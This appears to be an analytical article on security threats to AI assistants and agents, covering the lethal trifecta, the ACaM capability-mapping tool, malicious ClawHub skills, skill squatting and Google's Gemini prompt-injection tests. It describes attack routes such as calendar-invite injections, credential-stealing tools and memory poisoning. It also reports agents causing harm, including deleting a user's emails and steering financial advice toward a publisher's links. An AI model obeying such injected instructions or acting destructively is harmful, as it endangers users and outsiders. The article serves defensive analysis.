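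Some newer classifications address combinations separately. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to systems that use MCP, has an entry for chains in which each tool complies with security policy, such as a database query followed by an email. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies agents on six axes and discusses OpenClaw's lethal trifecta separately. It warns that an attacker who exploits the trifecta can also alter OpenClaw's memory files, so the malicious behaviour survives a restart.

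An analyst using the matrix could do something similar by recording Meta's three properties for each connection. *AgentRedBench* (2026) explains why analysts should examine each connection separately. Hostile text arrives through one connection that the agent reads, and the harm happens through another that it can write to.

| Connection | A: Can a stranger put text into it? | B: Does it hold private data? | C: Can the assistant send or change anything through it? |
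|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, read only | Yes, by sending an email | Yes | No |
| Calendar, read only | Yes, by sending an invitation | Yes | No |
| Notes that only the user writes | No | Yes | No |
| Web page reader | Yes | No | Yes, if it can open any address |

Combining the web page reader with the mailbox, calendar or notes completes the trifecta, even though all four tools appear only to read. The mailbox, calendar and notes are safe from this kind of theft as long as the assistant cannot send anything out.

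### Tools with undisclosed abilities

To fill in such a table, an analyst must know what each tool does, and usually learns this from the tool's description. The language model reads the same description when it decides which tool to call. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast, as described, but whose code also reads a file of credentials and sends them out with the request. The model never sees the code, so it leaks the credentials whenever someone asks about the weather. The paper cites earlier measurements of MCP tools, in which description and code did not match in 10% to 13% of cases.

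"Capability laundering" is a threat in which an agent has a dangerous capability that none of its tools' descriptions declares. An attacker may have planted it, or a programmer may have changed the code and forgotten to update the description. The capability can also arise when tools are combined. For example, a news tool stores its access token in memory that it shares with other tools, and another tool sends the contents of that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool does its own job, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it.

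#### How ACaM works

ACaM maps an agent's capabilities from its source code, before the agent runs. It first divides the code into components, such as tools, and "conduits", the channels through which data enters or leaves them (files, network calls, shared memory). Each conduit is labelled public, internal or secret.

A conventional program analysis then traces how data moves. When a component writes something sensitive into a conduit, the analysis raises the conduit's label. In the example, the shared memory is labelled internal at first and becomes secret once the news tool stores its token there.

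Next, ACaM fills in 19 core properties for every component, including whether it reads secrets, contacts outside servers or runs newly generated code. Nearly all are answered yes, no or unknown. The program analysis settles whatever follows directly from the code, and a language model assesses the rest, such as whether a certain check controls access to something privileged. The model cannot change what the program analysis has established. It can also give a conditional answer, for example, that the preferences tool leaks a secret only if the news tool writes one into the shared memory.

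ACaM resolves these conditions across the whole agent in rounds until nothing changes. This produces a graph of components and conduits with their properties, and ACaM searches the graph for dangerous patterns. A pattern specifies a starting point, an end point and the properties required in between. For theft, the pattern is a path from a secret to an outside server, and here ACaM finds the one that runs from the token through the news tool, the shared memory and the preferences tool.

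#### How well it worked

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public code repositories. For the scored tests, they used ten of these, plus 14 altered copies in which they had hidden one or two routes for stealing a secret. They worked out the correct answers for all 24 by hand.

| Method | Capability properties (macro-F1) | Hidden routes (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.983 | 0.980 |
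| Program analysis alone | 0.934 (ACaM without its language model) | 0.342 (Pysa, an existing tool) |
| Language model alone | 0.814 | 0.903 |

F1 combines precision, the share of reported capabilities that are real, with recall, the share of real capabilities that the method reports. Suppose twelve components read secrets, and a method reports ten, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 0.82. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. If most correct answers were "no", a program that always answered "no" would have high accuracy but a poor macro-F1.

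Each hidden route is scored on seven facts, including which tool starts it, which secret it takes, its path through the code and how the secret leaves. A fact counts 1 if it is fully right and 0.5 if partly right, and the total is divided by seven. ACaM got every fact right for 11 of the 14 altered agents, and its lowest score was 0.857, or six out of seven. It scored almost 8 points higher than the best language model. Weak prompting probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tried three prompting strategies and used whichever did best on each agent. The language models usually identified the secret and how it left, but they failed to give the full path 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

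These scores come from a small and rather favourable test. The 14 altered agents are variants of the same ten programs, and ACaM's developers planted every hidden route themselves, each time to steal a secret. The results show that ACaM can follow such routes through real code, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle other attacks, or an attacker who knows how it works.

Some evidence from unaltered code supports it. ACaM found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials across all 43 agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. They built working exploits for ten of ACaM's findings, and six of these exploits let an attacker run arbitrary code. In two cases the attacker's code ran as the agent started up, before any language model made a decision, so a safer model would not have prevented the attack.

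ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only a language model checked. The model accepted more than 98% of the candidates, so it was a weak filter. Most of these paths (1,692) were routes for indirect prompt injection, an average of 39 per agent. A developer would still have to decide which to deal with first. Since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these 43 agents, the test cannot show how many ACaM missed.

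ACaM needs source code and so far works only on Python. It cannot analyze a remote service whose code is private, and its threat model excludes code written specifically to defeat analysis. When ACaM cannot resolve something, it generally takes the cautious option and marks it "unknown", but it can miss a secret file whose name the program assembles while running. An outsider grading a commercial assistant, as TrendAI did with Umi, could not use ACaM, but the assistant's maker could use it and publish the 19 answers beside a capability profile without releasing the code.

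*AgentTrap* (2026) describes third-party skills as workflows that influence how the model interprets its task, rather than as just prompts or just code. A skill with harmless code can still contain a written instruction to email the user's notes to its author, so a reviewer has to check the instructions as well as the code.

### Profiles that go out of date

Any new tool can make a profile out of date. OpenClaw's users can add skills whenever they like, and malicious skills have already turned up in use.

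The threat a new tool adds depends on the tools already there. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports that OpenClaw makes at least 15 tools available in every session. Adding one tool to a set of 15 creates 15 new pairs and 105 new groups of three, any of which might be dangerous even if the new tool is harmless alone.

#### Periodic review

Periodic review by a person is the simplest remedy, and it can catch problems that no program checks for. But if a company reviews an assistant every three months, a skill installed the day after a review can run unexamined for almost three months. Repeating the review whenever a tool, a permission or the software version changes would be better, but still too slow for an assistant at level 4 of ecosystem integration, which may discover a taxi company's booking service in the middle of a task and use it seconds later.

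#### Developer declarations

The assistant's software can track such changes if tools declare their Rule of Two properties when an agent calls them, as Meta suggests. It could then combine the properties of all the tools used in a session. If the session has already used a calendar (A and B) and the next tool is a web page reader (A and C), the session would have all three properties, and the software can block the call or ask the user.

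However, a declaration is also a description, so it could have the same mismatches that motivated ACaM. A malicious developer will lie, and an honest one may declare only A for a web page reader without realising that the tool can also send data.

#### Automatic inventories

An automatic inventory avoids relying on the developer's word. ACaM took an average of 57 seconds and cost about 77 cents per agent, so a company could run it after every change to the code. Spera proposes a fast way to repeat the check for dangerous combinations. The analyst works out in advance the smallest sets of abilities that together lead to a forbidden result. An assistant is unsafe if it currently has every ability in any one of these sets. Working out the sets can take a lot of computation, but checking a new tool against the finished list is easy. The list depends on the rules used to make it, though, so someone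 has to know that reading files and sending messages together make theft possible before the program can check for it.

#### Limits on tools for each task

Another approach is to give the assistant only the tools its current task requires, so that its profile matters less. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is authorised to do there. For example, a user who connects her mailbox so that the assistant can find a flight confirmation has not asked it to send any email.

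*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that limits an agent's abilities before it starts. The agent must first submit a manifest that lists the websites, files, tools and outputs the task needs, and the points at which a person must confirm. The system creates no interface for anything outside the list. New skills go through an admission process, and an agent cannot add abilities to itself while it runs. This prevents an assistant from gaining unexpected abilities in the middle of a task, but it also prevents it from booking a taxi through a service that nobody has approved. The design depends on trustworthy manifests, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker may still combine permitted abilities.

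Sidik and Rokach tested a less drastic version, called AgentWarden, on OpenClaw. They found that summarising a document used one of the 15 available tools. AgentWarden predicts the type of task from the user's first message, hides the tools that such a task should not need, and checks each tool call before it takes effect. For summaries, it left four tools and hid all those the researchers considered dangerous, such as one that runs system commands.

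AgentWarden did much less against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests with hostile instructions in emails, files and similar content, attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that the instructions arrive in what a tool returns, whereas AgentWarden controls which tools the agent calls. But these instructions can do harm only through a tool, so most of the successful attacks presumably used tools that the task permitted.

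The four tools that AgentWarden left for summaries show how that could happen. Two search and retrieve from the assistant's memory, one reads files and one fetches web pages. The memory and files can hold private data, while a web page can contain a stranger's instructions and its address can carry data out. The set is 73% smaller but may still contain all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The assistant could do without the web tool when summarising a document already on the user's computer. An attacker who had hidden an instruction in the document would then have no obvious way to receive any data.

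## Have the anticipated attacks happened?

Since Ciancaglini and colleagues published their list of nine threats in December 2024, criminals have tried at least two of them on real users. In early 2026, criminals uploaded many malicious skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, some with names resembling those of legitimate ones. The evidence for most of the other threats is thin or unclear.

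In the table below, "attack on real users" means that someone outside a research project set up the attack where ordinary users could fall for it, even if nobody knows how many did. "Researchers' demonstration" means that researchers successfully tested the attack on a real product. "Undetermined" means that the studies discussed here contain no clear case. This is a weaker claim than "none found", which would require someone to have looked in the right places. Most of these studies scanned skill marketplaces, and such scans cannot detect a web page designed to attract assistants' searches or an assistant that deceives its user in a private conversation.

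| Threat | Closest documented case | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Skill squatting | Look-alike packages in ClawHub, 2026 | Attack on real users |
| Trojan skill | ClawHub skills that led to password-stealing malware, 2026 | Attack on real users |
| Metaverse avatar phishing | No clear case | Undetermined |
| Digital assistant social engineering | Gemini reads out a false diagnosis and recommends an investment, 2025 | Researchers' demonstration |
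| Malvertising | A finance skill that steered its users' choices, but without using their social circles, 2026 | Undetermined |
| Spear phishing | Researchers argued that Gemini could show its user a phishing link, but did not test it, 2025 | Undetermined |
| Semantic search abuse | Researchers warned of fake restaurant listings with hidden instructions, 2025 | Undetermined |
| Agents abuse | The same finance skill, which took its recommendations from its publisher's server, 2026 | Attack on real users, but only a partial match |
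| Malicious external assistants | No clear case | Undetermined |

The two warnings from 2025 come from Nassi and colleagues. They also expected trouble from software that summarises incoming messages automatically, because an attacker's text could reach the model without the user asking anything. They did not test this either.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an obvious place for malicious external assistants to appear. According to Trend Micro, OpenClaw's ability to communicate with other agents led to Moltbook's creation. That ability also gives OpenClaw the level of ecosystem integration that the threat requires. A clear case would be an agent on Moltbook getting somebody else's assistant to hand over data or do something harmful. Trend Micro reports that misconfigured OpenClaw installations and unvetted skills have exposed millions of records, including private messages and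 access tokens, but it does not attribute any of these leaks to a hostile agent.

### Malicious skills in ClawHub

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills in ClawHub and reported in early February 2026 that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. According to SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills*, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Each skill came with instructions to install other software first. On Windows this was a keylogger, which records what someone types. On Macs it was a program that can steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. More than 100 skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others as YouTube utilities or finance trackers.

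These were trojan skills much as Ciancaglini and colleagues described them, and some also involved squatting. CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions* counts over two dozen packages that imitated ClawHub's own tools, with names such as "clawhubb". *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

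Other counts vary widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 from ClawHub, while *Technical Report* (2026) lists only 76, all confirmed by hand. That count leaves out suspicious skills the researchers had no time to review, but counts a skill again if it was republished under another name. The counts therefore differ mostly because of method and date, and none is a reliable total.

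None of these sources gives the number of people who lost money or passwords. Download figures would normally give a rough idea, but the attackers had inflated them. There is strong evidence that criminals attempted these attacks on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeeded.

Several of the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, but university researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, which serve programming agents such as Claude Code. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in an isolated environment, with fake credentials as bait. They then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. Of these, 54.1% came from one actor who impersonated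 well-known brands. The share of malicious skills, 0.16%, is far below Koi's 12% for ClawHub, but the two are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues counted only skills that showed malicious behavior during testing.

ClawHub introduced automatic screening after the February reports. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two of them, uploaded in May, delivered Mac malware using nearly the same method as the ClawHavoc skills, and one of the two had passed ClawHub's automatic audit. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

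One of the five is the closest known match for "agents abuse", the threat in which an attacker feeds false data to the services an assistant consults. The skill offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, it made the assistant download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, along with an instruction to always use the links provided. The publisher earned a commission on those links and could change the list at any time, so he still controlled the assistant's advice after the user had installed the skill.

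The match is partial because Ciancaglini and colleagues expected an attacker to corrupt a service the assistant already relies on, whereas this publisher supplied both the skill and the service. They also expected counterfeit goods and scams, but some products on this list may have been real. In that case, the user lost impartial advice but not necessarily money.

### How much foresight did the list require?

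A forecast deserves little credit if everyone in the field already knew about the attack, and skill squatting was six years old when the matrix appeared. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) played Alexa 11,460 recordings of 188 single words, spoken by 60 Americans from six dialect regions. They played each recording 50 times because Alexa did not always transcribe it the same way.

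Alexa transcribed 68.9% of the words correctly. An attacker would be more interested in the 24 words that it got wrong more than half the time, with the same wrong word making up more than half the errors. For example, it tended to transcribe "coal" as "call" and "luck" as "lock". Eight of the 24 errors involved words that sound identical, such as "sail" and "sale", and ten came from confusing a single sound.

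Kumar and colleagues then tested whether such errors could send a user to the wrong skill. They used recordings of 30 speakers to find 27 words that Alexa predictably misheard. For each word they built two skills, one with the correct name and one with the name Alexa was likely to hear instead. When they played the other 30 speakers' recordings, Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. It did so more than half the time for 18 pairs, and every time for three. The researchers worked in a developer environment and never published a malicious skill.

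They also showed that an attacker could choose his victims to some extent, because Alexa misheard different words from different people. Names chosen for speakers from one region worked significantly better on them than on everyone else in 8 of 11 tests. Names aimed at men or at women worked significantly better on the intended group in 10 of 12 tests.

In Amazon's store, the researchers found 381 pairs of existing skills that Alexa might confuse, but no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name to cause confusion. A user of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, had complained that it told him about fish. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a later study of 90,194 Alexa skills, found no substantial abuse of skill squatting. Ciancaglini and colleagues therefore listed a known attack that criminals had hardly used. Listing it took some judgement rather than foresight, and they were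 right that it still mattered.

Trend Micro was less successful in predicting which assistants the attack would affect. It expected the attack to be a minor concern for assistants that converse well, but the look-alike packages in ClawHub don't depend on speech. People can misread or mistype a name however well the assistant converses.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user asks an assistant for a popular skill by name, the underlying language model sometimes invents an address for it. Different models often invent the same address, so an attacker can register it in advance. When the researchers did this in tests of OpenClaw with three language models, the assistant fetched their planted skill in at least 80% of attempts. The complete attack, in which the assistant also followed the skill's instructions, succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts,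 depending on the model and the type of instruction.

The samples are small, and Spira and colleagues deliberately chose names that models often get wrong. The figures are therefore a rough guide to what a careful attacker could achieve, and the failure rate for an ordinary installation is probably much lower. Even so, they are a good reason to keep skill squatting on the list of threats for an assistant with excellent conversational ability.

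Trojan skills were even less novel, since criminals have long hidden malware in browser extensions and in the packages that programmers download. *MalSkillBench* reports that 607 of its 703 malicious skills (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc, and describes most of the sample as familiar supply-chain abuse, "not a new class of attack".

The capability levels do little to explain why the attacks came in 2026, since Alexa had third-party skills long before then. But an Alexa skill runs on its developer's server and exchanges messages with the user, whereas an OpenClaw skill has broad access to the user's computer, including the files and passwords on it. ClawHub also accepted skills from anyone with an account more than a week old. Neither change would appear in the matrix, because its scales don't cover where a skill runs or who may publish one.

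A forecast should also be narrow enough for events to contradict it. "Digital assistant social engineering" covers nearly any false message that an attacker gets an assistant to pass on, so a single successful prompt injection was almost certain to confirm it. "Agents abuse" is more specific, and Unit 42 considers the finance skill's technique new, so this category is the best candidate for real foresight, although the match is imperfect. The list has no dates, so phishing by lifelike avatars could first appear in 2030 and still count as a successful forecast.

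### The tests on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues carried out the most detailed of these demonstrations on a product already in use. In early 2025 they attacked Gemini's web and mobile applications and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. Their 14 scenarios fall into five classes. The ratings in the table are theirs, and the capability levels are estimates based on the wording of the original scales.

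| Class | Scenarios and risk ratings | Lowest levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: the planted text affects the current conversation | Abusive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) | Agency 0, ecosystem integration 1 |
| Long-term memory poisoning: the text enters the assistant's saved information | Disinformation (low) | As above, with user knowledge 1 |
| Tool misuse: the agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding appointments (medium) | Agency 1, task complexity 3, ecosystem integration 1 |
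| Automatic agent invocation: the text sets off a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) | Agency 1, task complexity 3, ecosystem integration 2 |
| Automatic app invocation: the assistant launches other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) | As above, with ubiquity 2 |

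No attack class needs more than the middle level of any scale in the matrix. Whether an attack can delete an appointment or let a stranger watch the user on video depends mostly on which apps the assistant can open. Alexa already had enough agency for all five classes, but it presumably could not have followed instructions in a calendar title, because it matched its user's speech to fixed commands. Gemini has a language model that may follow instructions in any text it processes. The matrix has no scale for this behavior, although all five classes depend on it.

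#### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They graded each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact from negligible to critical, and kept the highest of the four grades. Opening a window costs the user nothing and is easy to reverse, but they graded it critical because someone could then photograph the user at home.

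The paper's likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. By the definitions in the paper's text, a typical attack scores as follows.

| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
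| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | An everyday request, such as asking what is on the calendar | 2 |

The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

The researchers report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their individual ratings put ten of the 14 (71%) in that range. The higher figure may come from their summary table, which lists video streaming twice, making it 11 of 15 (73%).

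The researchers did not carry out all 14 scenarios themselves. They argue that phishing and the worm would work because similar attacks did, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Eight of the other 11 scenarios rated high or above, so excluding these three barely changes the percentage with those ratings.

The percentage depends much more on the impact grades than on the likelihood grades. Lowering every likelihood by one step would still leave the same ten threats at high or above. But switching on someone's boiler or lights counts as a moderate impact on safety, which is enough for a high rating when the attack is likely. If these two scenarios were graded as minor nuisances instead, eight of the 14 threats, or 57%, would be high or above. The percentage describes scenarios that the researchers chose, not the share of Gemini's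 users in danger, and the study does not report that criminals had used any of these attacks.

#### Google's response

The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with the problem. It added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that try to detect planted instructions. Google says it tested these defences against the original attacks and many variations, and released them to all users before the study came out. Its statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

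Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed defences, which partly overlap with Google's, would reduce every threat to medium or lower. They did not test this, and the estimate is fragile. With the defences in place, their six likelihood scores average 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One score assumes that an attacker would need months to find a way around the defences. If an attacker found one within a few weeks, the average would be 1.33 and six of the threats would be rated high again.

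### What the list left out

The Gemini attacks begin with indirect prompt injection, and the attacks on OpenClaw by Spira and colleagues also rely on it. Ciancaglini and colleagues mention prompt injection only in their recommendations, where they advise protecting the services that assistants use from "attacks like prompt injections and information poisoning". None of their nine threats is named after it, and they give it no threat range, although researchers had already described the indirect form in 2023.

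The list leaves out prompt injection but includes two other ways into an assistant, skill squatting and trojan skills. The omission therefore can't be explained by saying that the list covers only what an attacker does after getting in, although the entry on spear phishing does start with an assistant that somebody has already compromised. Because of this omission, a company that checked a product like Gemini against the nine threats would have had no particular reason to ask who can write in the user's calendar.

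The matrix also omits memory poisoning. The nearest entry is malvertising, in which an attacker corrupts what the assistant knows about its user's social circle. Otherwise, Ciancaglini and colleagues treat an assistant's knowledge mainly as something to steal or exploit. Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT and Gemini around the time the matrix appeared or soon afterwards. *MalSkillBench* describes two malicious ClawHub skills that redefine the assistant's identity and goals, so criminals may have tried something similar since then.

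The list also leaves out harm without an attacker, such as when OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's emails. This omission is understandable because Ciancaglini and colleagues set out to think like criminals, but losing an inbox is about as bad for the user whether or not a criminal was involved.

In every entry on the list, the victim is the assistant's user, but assistants can also harm outsiders. Unit 42 also found a skill that made its users' assistants pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher bought a new token cheaply before the public launch, and outside buyers could then mistake the assistants' coordinated activity for real demand. Spira and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine hijacked assistants' computers into a botnet, a network the attacker controls and can use to overload other people's websites. Trend Micro itself has found criminals on an underground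 forum discussing OpenClaw skills for this purpose.

Ciancaglini and colleagues can reasonably reply that an omission is not a false prediction, since they call the list non-exhaustive and present it as a demonstration of how to use the matrix. Nobody could have listed every attack two years in advance. This reply is more convincing for memory poisoning than for prompt injection, which they knew about and mentioned in the same article. But if the list may omit even a well-known attack, a manufacturer cannot treat a product as safe from an attack merely because the list does not include it.

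They also invite readers to extend their work, and some of the gaps are easy to fill. Memory poisoning could become a tenth threat, with a minimum of level 1 for both user knowledge and ecosystem integration. Accidents are harder to add. Autonomy would be the natural scale for a range, since the assistant in the deleted inbox incident can act without approval, but an assistant that asks before every step can still delete the wrong emails if its user approves without reading.
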